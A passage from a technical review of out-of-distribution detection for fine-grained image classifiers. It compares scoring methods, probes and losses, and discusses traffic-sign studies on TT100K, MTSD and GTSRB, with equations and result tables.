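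NegLabel uses a fixed list of unrelated words in place of stored images, so the ratio of known to unknown images hardly affects it. DynProto degrades because known images get into its stores. During its first five batches of 512 images, it stores any image whose score would fall among the lowest 5% of training image scores. At 500 to 1, those batches contain about five unknown images and should add well over 100 known ones to the stores. Mixing artificial noise images into the stream lowered the FPR95 at that ratio to 39%. Noise looks nothing like a bird, though, so it is doubtful that this would help with rare look-alike species.

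### How the choice of test set changes the ranking

Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built several benchmarks from ImageNet and Places365 by varying the rule for how similar a class must be to the training classes to count as known. The detectors' measured performance depended on the rule.

The DomainNet experiment of Long and colleagues is a clearer example, because the best score depended on which style of picture was held out. For the networks trained to recognise objects, ODIN had the highest AUROC of the ten scores, 93.8%, when line drawings were the new style. Its AUROC fell to 63.7% with infographics and to 47.0%, below chance, with clip art. The nearest-neighbour score was second with line drawings, at 88.0%, but first with infographics, at 82.7%, and clip art, at 73.7%. Although the experiment tested new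 styles rather than new classes, researchers who tested only on line drawings would have recommended ODIN.

For new object classes the same three experiments agreed better. MSP stayed between 73.1% and 76.3%, while ODIN ranged from 64.8% to 73.2%.

### The separability probe

A low AUROC can mean that the network's features lack the necessary information or that the score does not use it. To tell these apart, Long and colleagues freeze the network and train a linear probe on its features to separate known from unknown images, using labelled examples that include half of the unknown images and an equal number of known ones. The probe's AUROC is the separability. A real detector could not be built this way because the probe requires labelled examples of the unknowns.

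On SSB-hard with a ResNet-50, the probe reached 96.8%, while the best of the ten scores reached 77.2%. The gap was similar with the ViT, at 96.3% against 72.7%. Long and colleagues conclude that the features contain a difference that current detectors fail to capture, and they recommend SSB-hard as a worthwhile research problem.

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the known embeddings have 2,048 dimensions and scatter around a single centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The unknown ones scatter in the same way around a point 2.62 units away. A probe that has learned the direction of the shift reaches an AUROC of 96.8%. A score that measures only the distance from the known centre reaches about 53%, because the shift changes that distance far less than random variation in the other 2,047 directions does. A detector therefore needs the direction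 of the shift, which the probe learns from the unknown images themselves. Du and colleagues saw a comparable drop when their linear classifier was trained on unrelated images instead.

The gap to the probe is therefore a poor estimate of how much a better score could gain. DynProto reached 86.25% with a ResNet-50, which shows that some of the gap can be closed, but it too learned from the unknown images, although without their labels.

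The probe may instead be detecting where the images came from. Its results on images of known classes support this. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, and the probe separated it from the originals with an AUROC of 98.7%. For ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as paintings, toys and the like, the AUROC was 96.4%. Neither dataset contains new classes, so an AUROC near 97% does not prove that the features distinguish new classes from known ones.

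The probe reached only 66.5% on ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of the known classes, collected by imitating the original procedure. The smaller size of ImageNet-V2 does not explain this, because the probe still reached 95.4% on SSB-hard with a tenth of that dataset, about as many images as half of ImageNet-V2's 10,000. Replacing the linear classifier with a two-layer network changed the figures to 68.9% on ImageNet-V2 and 98.6% on SSB-hard. So carefully re-collected images differ only slightly from the originals in their features. The SSB-hard images come from the same larger database as ImageNet, which makes it unlikely that their origin accounts for most of the 96.8%, though no experiment has ruled it out.

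The probe may also simply have learned to recognise the particular classes in SSB-hard, since Long and colleagues describe its training set as half of the unknown dataset, apparently without separating it by class. Features that distinguish 1,000 classes can probably distinguish many others, so a linear classifier could separate almost any group of classes from any other. Fitting the probe on some unknown classes and testing it on different ones would help check this, as would labelling a random half of the known classes "unknown" and seeing whether the probe separates those just as well. A fine-grained version with held-out species from one collection would rule out the images' origin as an explanation.

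### What a fine-grained evaluation should report

Retraining a network and redrawing the split can change results by different amounts, so the variation from one cannot be used to estimate the variation from the other. On the dog breeds, the nearest-neighbour score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points over nine training runs with one choice of breeds, but 2.6 over three choices of breeds. For ASH, the standard deviation was 1.7 points between runs and 0.3 between choices. A comparison of two losses needs several splits with several runs on each. It should report the difference between the losses on every split as well as any average, because one loss can be five points better on one set of species and three points worse on another.

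Results on a ResNet should be accompanied by results on at least one network that normalises its final features, such as a ViT or a ConvNeXt. Both networks should have the same pre-training data. Otherwise, the effects of architecture and pre-training data can't be separated, as in the comparison of a CNN and a ViT by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. The report should also list which held-out classes occur in the pre-training data. Nobody outside the company that trained CLIP can make this list for it, so CLIP results belong in a separate table.

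Results should include both AUROC and FPR95, broken down by how closely the unknown classes are related to the known ones, as in hierarchical AUROC. The 95% threshold does not always distinguish detectors more clearly, though Zhang and colleagues hoped it would. In the experiments of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, an average of 4.1 scores tied for the top under FPR95, compared with 2.5 under a measure that averages over all thresholds. FPR95 is still closer to what a user experiences.

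Information about unknown classes most easily leaks into a method during tuning. Krumpl and colleagues tuned their scores on a validation set that included OOD images, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used only known images, and Liu and colleagues allow either a validation set or rotated and blurred pictures as stand-ins for unknowns. For fine-grained work, the cleanest arrangement is to reserve a third group of classes for tuning. With 200 bird species, an experimenter might train on 120, tune on another 30 and test on the remaining 50, using the test set only once. A method that learns during testing, such as DynProto, should also be tested on streams in which only one bird in several hundred belongs to an unknown species.

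## Traffic signs: what the losses achieve on one fine-grained task

A 30 km/h speed limit sign differs from an 80 km/h sign in a single digit, and a left-turn sign is the mirror image of a right-turn sign. From a distance, such differences fill only a few pixels. Signs of one family share a colour and shape so that drivers can recognise the kind of message. An unknown sign will therefore often look much like several known ones.

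Sign sets also vary by country. Ruiz and Serrat (2022), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Traffic Sign Recognition*, know of no universal taxonomy of traffic signs and built a separate one for each of their two datasets. Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT100K) contains signs cropped from Chinese street panoramas. The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD) covers roads worldwide and was introduced in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019).

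Many signs are rare even within one country. In TT100K, only 45 of the 221 classes have more than 100 images. In *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception*, Lu, Xiu and colleagues (2025) blame this imbalance for the poor results of conventional convolutional networks on rare and OOD signs. They propose a system that combines images with text.

A sign classifier in a car depends on a detector that finds possible signs in each video frame. The detector mistakenly passes on some patches of wall, shop signs and brake lights. The classifier therefore has to reject both new types of sign, which are fine-grained OOD, and background patches, which are coarse-grained OOD.

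### Contrastive training and ODIN on Chinese signs

Masana and colleagues tested both kinds of loss on the traffic-sign dataset TT100K in 2018. They used half of the sign classes as known, set aside 20% as possible training outliers and kept 30% as unknown. Their network was a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers. They trained one copy with the contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other pairs apart. They then used distances in its 32-dimensional embedding to reject unknown inputs. They compared this with a cross-entropy network that used the post-hoc score ODIN.

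ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced, changes the maximum softmax probability in two ways. First, it divides every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$p_c(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

When $T$ is very large, the highest probability is close to

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar z$ is the average logit. The score then ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average, and a single close rival no longer matters much. Suppose a classifier knows ten signs. A known sign with a look-alike gets logits of 10 and 10 and eight zeros, and an unknown sign gets a 5 and nine zeros. Plain MSP is 0.50 for the known sign and 0.94 for the unknown one, which is the wrong order. With $T = 1000$ the values are 0.1008 and 0.1005, so the known sign comes out slightly ahead.

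Second, ODIN changes each pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. This step is meant to raise the scores of known images more than those of unknown ones, which widens the gap between them.

Masana and colleagues split the classes into known and unknown in two ways. In the main test they kept very similar signs together, so all speed limits, for example, fell on the same side of the split. They considered this more natural because a training set would rarely include some speed limits and omit others. In an additional test they drew ten random splits without this rule, so a left-turn sign could be known while the right-turn sign was unknown.

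The table gives the results of both tests. The last two rows of each group show contrastive training with outliers added, either signs from the reserved classes or background patches.

| Split | Method | Unknown signs: FPR95 | Unknown signs: AUROC | Background: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar signs grouped | ODIN | 8.74% | 97.82% | 22.42% |
| Similar signs grouped | Contrastive | 5.23% | 98.77% | 0.25% |
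| Similar signs grouped | Contrastive, sign outliers | 4.38% | 99.01% | 0.17% |
| Similar signs grouped | Contrastive, background outliers | 8.65% | 97.84% | 0.01% |
| Ten random splits | ODIN | 20.85% | 93.50% | 8.39% |
| Ten random splits | Contrastive | 21.05% | 94.18% | 1.91% |
| Ten random splits | Contrastive, sign outliers | 16.29% | 96.27% | 0.39% |
| Ten random splits | Contrastive, background outliers | 20.36% | 93.47% | 0.01% |

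With similar signs grouped, contrastive training beat ODIN on unknown signs by 3.5 points of FPR95. On the random splits it had no advantage in FPR95, and its lead of 0.7 points in AUROC was smaller than the variation between splits. The grouped result comes from a single split and could be due to chance, since the standard deviation of FPR95 across the random splits was 2.3 points for ODIN and 3.3 for contrastive training.

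The random splits are the more fine-grained test, because grouping removes the closest pairs of known and unknown signs. They also better match the situation of a car that crosses a border and encounters one unfamiliar variant of a familiar sign. The contrastive loss gave no clear benefit on the random splits.

Mirrored signs illustrate the view that class labels determine what can be detected. If the known classes include a left-turn sign but no two signs that differ only in direction, the labels don't require the network to represent direction. The same is true of a contrastive loss that uses those labels. Horizontal flipping, a common way to vary training photographs of birds, would make mirrored signs even harder to detect, because it trains the network to treat a mirrored arrow as the same class.

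The advantage on background patches is more convincing, because the contrastive network accepted far fewer of them in both tests. Accuracy on the known signs does not explain this, since the contrastive network was only slightly more accurate in the grouped test (98.93% against 98.29% for the cross-entropy network) and was less accurate on the random splits. In their general image tests, by contrast, the contrastive network with outliers classified only 54.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against about 80% for the cross-entropy networks. But the sign experiment changed the loss and the score together, so a cross-entropy network scored by distance might have rejected the background patches too.

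The outlier results agree with Zhang and colleagues' findings on birds and aircraft. Training on background patches almost eliminated errors on background patches, but it did not help with unknown signs on the random splits and made them harder to reject in the grouped test. Like Zhang and colleagues, Masana and colleagues explain this by where the images land in the embedding. Only training on sign outliers lowered the FPR95 for unknown signs on the random splits, from 21.05% to 16.29%. Masana and colleagues describe this test set as "seen", so its signs may come from the same classes as the outliers. If they do, 16.29% is too optimistic for entirely new signs.

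### Placing a new sign in a hierarchy

For a driver, "unknown sign" is less useful than "unknown speed limit". Ruiz and Serrat, who also worked on the 2018 study, therefore arranged the signs in a tree, with the known signs as leaves and parent classes such as "speed limit" and "prohibition" above them. A network that has learned the limits 10, 20, 50, 90 and 120 should assign a new limit of 30 to "speed limit".

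Their Hierarchical Cosine Loss learns a unit-length prototype for every leaf and parent. Its main term is CIDER's compactness term, a softmax over the cosines between the embedding and the prototypes, except that gradient descent updates the prototypes directly.

Parent classes have no images of their own, so in each pass through the data the method randomly relabels some of each leaf's images as the parent, then repeats this up the tree. A photograph of a 50 speed limit sign may be labeled "50" in one pass and "speed limit" in the next. The "speed limit" prototype therefore ends up close to what all speed limit signs have in common.

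Three further terms bring in the order of the classes. The first is zero when an image is closer to its own prototype than to any other. The second compares two other classes $j$ and $k$, where $j$ is nearer than $k$ to the image's class in the tree. With $\theta_j$ for the angle between the embedding and prototype $j$, it is

$$L_{\text{HT}} = \max(0,\ \cos\theta_k-\cos\theta_j)$$

Suppose the embedding of a photograph of a 30 speed-limit sign has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the "90" prototype and 0.5 with the prototype of a direction sign. The loss is then 0.1, and training adjusts the embedding or the prototypes until the "90" prototype is the closer of the two. The third term applies the same rule to the prototypes, with a margin of 0.05.

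At test time, the model adds a fixed bonus to the cosine similarity between the image and each parent prototype, then assigns the image to the prototype with the highest score. A sign assigned to a leaf counts as known, while one assigned to a parent counts as a new sign of that kind. The invented example below uses a bonus of 0.05.

| Sign | Cosine with "50" | Cosine with "speed limit" | With bonus | Answer |
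|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 50 (known) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 50 |
| 30 (new) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 | New speed limit |
| Blurred 50 (known) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 | New speed limit |

The bonus keeps the network from reading the 30 as a 50, but it also makes the network misplace the blurred 50. With a larger bonus, the network finds more new signs but misplaces more known ones, so Ruiz and Serrat report the share of new signs placed correctly at a given accuracy on known signs. At 80% accuracy on known signs, the method placed 81% of new signs correctly on TT100K and 36% on MTSD. At 90% accuracy, it placed 75% and 24% correctly.

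These figures don't measure how often the network rejected new signs, because a new speed limit assigned to "prohibition", one level too high, counts as an error even though the network recognised it as new. The average distance in the tree between the chosen class and the correct parent doesn't measure this either. Mistaking a new 30 sign for a 50 is one step from the correct parent, and so is calling it an unknown prohibition, but only the first mistake gives the car a wrong speed. On MTSD the average distance was 0.99 steps, or about 1.5 steps per misplaced sign, but these numbers are not enough to work out how many of the misplaced signs the network accepted as known.

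### What the cosine loss contributed

Ruiz and Serrat first fine-tuned a ResNet-101 on the signs with ordinary cross-entropy. They then froze it and trained only the last layer with each method, so every method used the same embeddings. TD+LOO, the first method in the table, classifies each sign level by level from the top of the tree. Relabel uses the same random relabelling as the cosine loss, but with an ordinary softmax. The table gives the share of new signs placed correctly when 70% of known signs are classified correctly.

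| Last layer | TT100K | MTSD |
|---|---|---|
| TD+LOO | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| Relabel | 48.7% | 24.6% |
| Cosine softmax alone | 83.9% | 37.6% |
| Full Hierarchical Cosine Loss | 83.7% | 40.5% |

Moving from Relabel to the cosine softmax gave the largest gain, 35 points on TT100K and 13 on MTSD. The terms that encode the taxonomy added nothing on TT100K and about three points on MTSD, or two at 80% known accuracy. All four methods still depend on the taxonomy for their parent classes, but adding rules about which signs should lie near each other contributed little. Because the network was frozen, these rules could only move the prototypes, whereas in a network still being trained they could also change the features.

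However, training the whole network with the Hierarchical Cosine Loss reduced the share of new signs placed correctly, at 80% known accuracy, from 81% to 51% on TT100K and from 36% to 31% on MTSD. Ruiz and Serrat suspect overfitting on the smaller dataset, and think it is easier to learn prototypes for fixed features than to learn prototypes and features together. The best embedding for a cosine classifier therefore came from cross-entropy. This counts against the claim that a distance loss has to shape the features, and in favour of fitting the last layer and the score to each other.

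The result did not carry over to birds. On CUB, at 50% known accuracy, Relabel placed 38.1% of new species correctly and the Hierarchical Cosine Loss 35.7%. Ruiz and Serrat explain that people designed signs to show their category, whereas a category such as "carnivore" has no single look. That is plausible, but the bird tests also used different features, taken from a network trained on ImageNet and not fine-tuned on birds.

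### Why the two sign datasets differ so much

The gap between 81% and 36% has several possible causes, one of which is the size of the tree. TT100K has 80 known signs under 14 parents, while MTSD has 164 under 40, with one more level. A new sign in MTSD can be assigned to more wrong parents, many of them close to the right one. For example, "no turn" is a child of "regulatory", and a new sign that forbids a turn is correct only under "no turn".

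Ruiz and Serrat merged MTSD signs that mean the same but look different, which reduced 313 classes to 203. For example, they combined five designs of a left-pointing chevron into one class and four designs of a no-parking sign into another. A single prototype then has to represent several designs. The same problem arises when male and female birds of the same species differ in plumage. Using several prototypes per class, as PALM does, might help, but Ruiz and Serrat did not try this.

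The images in MTSD also vary more. TT100K contains only standard round and triangular signs from one country, while MTSD adds direction, information and highway signs, photographed with many different cameras. When known signs are harder to classify, the classifier can give up less accuracy on them to detect new ones. A classifier that gets 98% of known signs right without a bonus for parents can lose 18 points before it reaches 80%, but one that starts at 92% can lose only 12, so its bonus has to stay smaller and more new signs are classified as known.

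No experiment separates these causes. Repeating the MTSD test with the original 313 classes would measure the effect of merging, and cutting its tree down to 14 parents would measure the effect of size. Until those tests are run, the 36% is probably the better estimate of performance in practice, since a classifier used in cars has to handle worn signs, unusual designs and images from several kinds of camera.

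In both datasets, classes with fewer than ten images were removed, and the 20% of remaining classes with the fewest images served as the new signs. Rare signs are a realistic choice of unknowns, but they are not necessarily similar to known signs. The results therefore average over an unknown mix of easy and hard cases.

### Rules about colour and shape

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has about 40,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, used it to test whether a detector can exploit each sign's fixed colour and shape. They trained separate networks to recognise the class, the colour and the shape, then checked the three predictions against rules, such as the rule that a stop sign must be a red octagon.

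A Markov logic network gives each rule $i$ a weight $w_i$, learned from known images. Let $\varphi_i(x)$ be 1 if the image satisfies the rule and 0 if not. The outlier score is

$$D(x) = -\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

Breaking a rule raises the score by that rule's weight. For the stop sign, this means a round "stop sign" scores about 4.89 higher than an octagonal one. The rules also show a user why the detector rejected an image, which a single confidence value cannot do.

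On their own the rules reached an AUROC of 86.2%. If nearly all known signs satisfy them, this means that roughly 28% of the unknown images satisfied them too, by chance. Kirchheim and Ortmeier therefore multiply the rule score by a second factor, which measures how unusual the image looks to an ordinary detector. Combined with an ensemble of networks, the rules raised AUROC on all but one of four architectures:

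| Network | Ensemble | Ensemble with rules |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| WideResNet-40 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The unknown images were scenes, everyday objects, plants, animals and random noise, with no traffic signs among them. The test is therefore coarse-grained, and plain MSP already reached 98.96% on the WideResNet-40. The results show that both convolutional networks and a transformer trained to classify signs can reject images of other things, but an AUROC of 99.9% on this test does not measure how well they would reject a new type of sign.

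The form of the rules suggests that they would miss a new sign with the same colours and shape as a known one. Suppose the 30 limit is missing from training and the class network classifies it as a 50. The other two networks correctly predict the colours and round shape that the rule for a 50 requires, so the image breaks no rule and its score does not rise. The rules could help with a new sign from another family, such as a blue disc that the class network classifies as a red one. They would also reject some known signs, such as a blue stop sign. Kirchheim and Ortmeier expect many people to regard this sign as OOD, but by the class-based definition it is still a stop sign, and a car should stop at it.

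The three networks need to make independent mistakes. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier gave them a shared body with separate last layers, the AUROC of the rules alone fell to 53.6%, close to guessing. Adding the rules to the ensemble then lowered its AUROC slightly, from 99.14% to 98.88%. This is probably because features that lead one last layer to predict a stop sign also lead the other two to predict red and octagonal.

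### New signs among five known ones

A second GTSRB study, *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition* (Nag, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2021), did use other signs as the unknowns. It trained on 22 of the sign classes and tested on the other 21. Each test round draws five classes and gives the network either one or five labelled photographs of each. The network must then classify 50 new photographs of those five signs and reject 50 photographs of other signs. The results are averages over 800 rounds.

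The method, ReFOCS, uses the official drawing that exists for every sign. A network computes an embedding of the photograph and is trained to redraw the clean sign from it, without the background, shadows and blur. The result should match one of the five official drawings if the sign is known, and none of them if it is unknown. A small final network computes a probability that the sign is unknown from the embedding, the class probabilities and the errors between the result and each of the five drawings.

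Training imitates the test by treating some of the 22 training classes as unknown signs in each round. The final network thus learns from real examples of unfamiliar signs, much as Masana and colleagues trained on unfamiliar digits, and must then generalize to classes absent from training.

The table gives accuracy on known signs and AUROC for rejecting unknown ones, with five photographs per class. The last two columns give results for networks trained on all 43 German signs and tested on the Chinese signs in TT100K.

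| Method | German: accuracy | German: AUROC | Chinese: accuracy | Chinese: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 91.8% | 70.7% | 80.5% | 62.1% |
| Prototypical network with OpenMax | 91.9% | 86.7% | 64.4% | 68.8% |
| PEELER | 93.9% | 91.0% | 79.0% | 73.3% |
| ReFOCS | 94.2% | 94.8% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On German signs, the four methods differ by less than three points in accuracy but by 24 in AUROC. Much of the AUROC gap comes from the choice of score. OpenMax adjusts the trained prototypical network's class probabilities using statistics of its outputs, and this alone added 16 points. Nag and colleagues scored the plain prototypical network by its highest probability rather than by distance to the prototypes, so its weak result may reflect an unsuitable score more than an unsuitable loss, as in the comparison by Genç and colleagues.

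PEELER also treats some classes as unknown during training, and trains the network to make uncertain predictions on them. ReFOCS's AUROC was 4 points higher than PEELER's with five photographs per class and 13 points higher with only one, where it reached 93.0%. Clean drawings seem to help most when there are few photographs to form a prototype from.

The change of country lowered every method's AUROC by 8 to 18 points. Replacing the official drawing with the most typical photograph made little difference on German signs, but lowered AUROC on Chinese signs from 85.3% to 79.5%. The two sets share four classes, according to *Variational Prototyping-Encoder* (2019), the source of the idea of redrawing the official sign.

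This test is also easier than it looks because it has only five known classes. If an unknown sign has a single look-alike among the other 20 test classes, that look-alike is one of the five known signs in only a quarter of the rounds. A classifier in a car has a hundred or more known signs, and the look-alike is nearly always among them. Nag and colleagues do not break down their results by similarity. An earlier study, *Co-domain Embedding using Deep Quadruplet Networks for Unseen Traffic Sign Recognition* (2017), had also divided GTSRB into 22 seen and 21 unseen classes, with the rarest classes unseen. If Nag and colleagues kept that division, their unknown signs are the rare ones, like those of Ruiz and Serrat, and not the hardest.

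### Unknown signs on video from a moving car

All these tests use separate, mostly legible images. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) built Edge-TSR, a complete system for a small dashboard computer, and tested it on continuous video from Indian roads. Three existing sign recognisers lost 20 to 30 points of detection quality when tested on raw recordings instead of images selected from them. Results on cropped signs therefore probably overstate performance in a moving car, for both known and unknown signs.

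Edge-TSR finds possible signs in every third frame, follows each one from frame to frame, and classifies it with a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on 41 classes. It can answer "unknown", but Mishra and colleagues state that the classifier cannot reliably abstain on signs it has not learned. The only rule they describe for this answer changes the label "advertisement" to "unknown" if the image is less than 50 pixels wide or high, which filters out roadside clutter.

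One video was recorded in places with unfamiliar signs. Accuracy there was 37.1%, compared with 75.3% in dense city traffic. The detector's performance fell much less, so the classifier is the weak point. The video mixes signs from new classes with known signs in unusual shapes, materials or lettering. The accuracy covers both, so it doesn't measure how often the system accepts a new sign as a known one.

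In one frame, Edge-TSR labelled a decorative board "direction" with 89% confidence. The board was not a traffic sign, but it was blue and rectangular with white text, like the direction signs in training. Such errors are especially harmful on video because the system can lock a wrong label. It locks a label once at least three of the last five classifications give that label with an average confidence above 60%. Another label can then replace it only if three of five classifications give the new label with an average confidence at least five points higher, here about 94%. The system also ignores any "unknown" result after it locks a sign label.

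Locking and voting work well for known signs. They raised accuracy in city traffic from 64.8% to 75.3%, because they suppress brief errors from blur or glare. But when the classifier confidently mislabels a new sign, they make the error persist. A system meant to reject new signs would need to release a lock after repeated uncertain predictions, and could average an OOD score over the frames just as it now counts votes.

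Mishra and colleagues suggest adding the energy score or a distance to prototypes. Either would fit the hardware, since both reuse numbers that the classifier already computes. The methods that use several networks are harder to fit. In a 55-minute drive, the system ran at 16.2 frames per second, just above the 15 that Mishra and colleagues require, and the classifier took about 35 milliseconds per sign. Adding separate colour and shape networks of the same size would triple that time.
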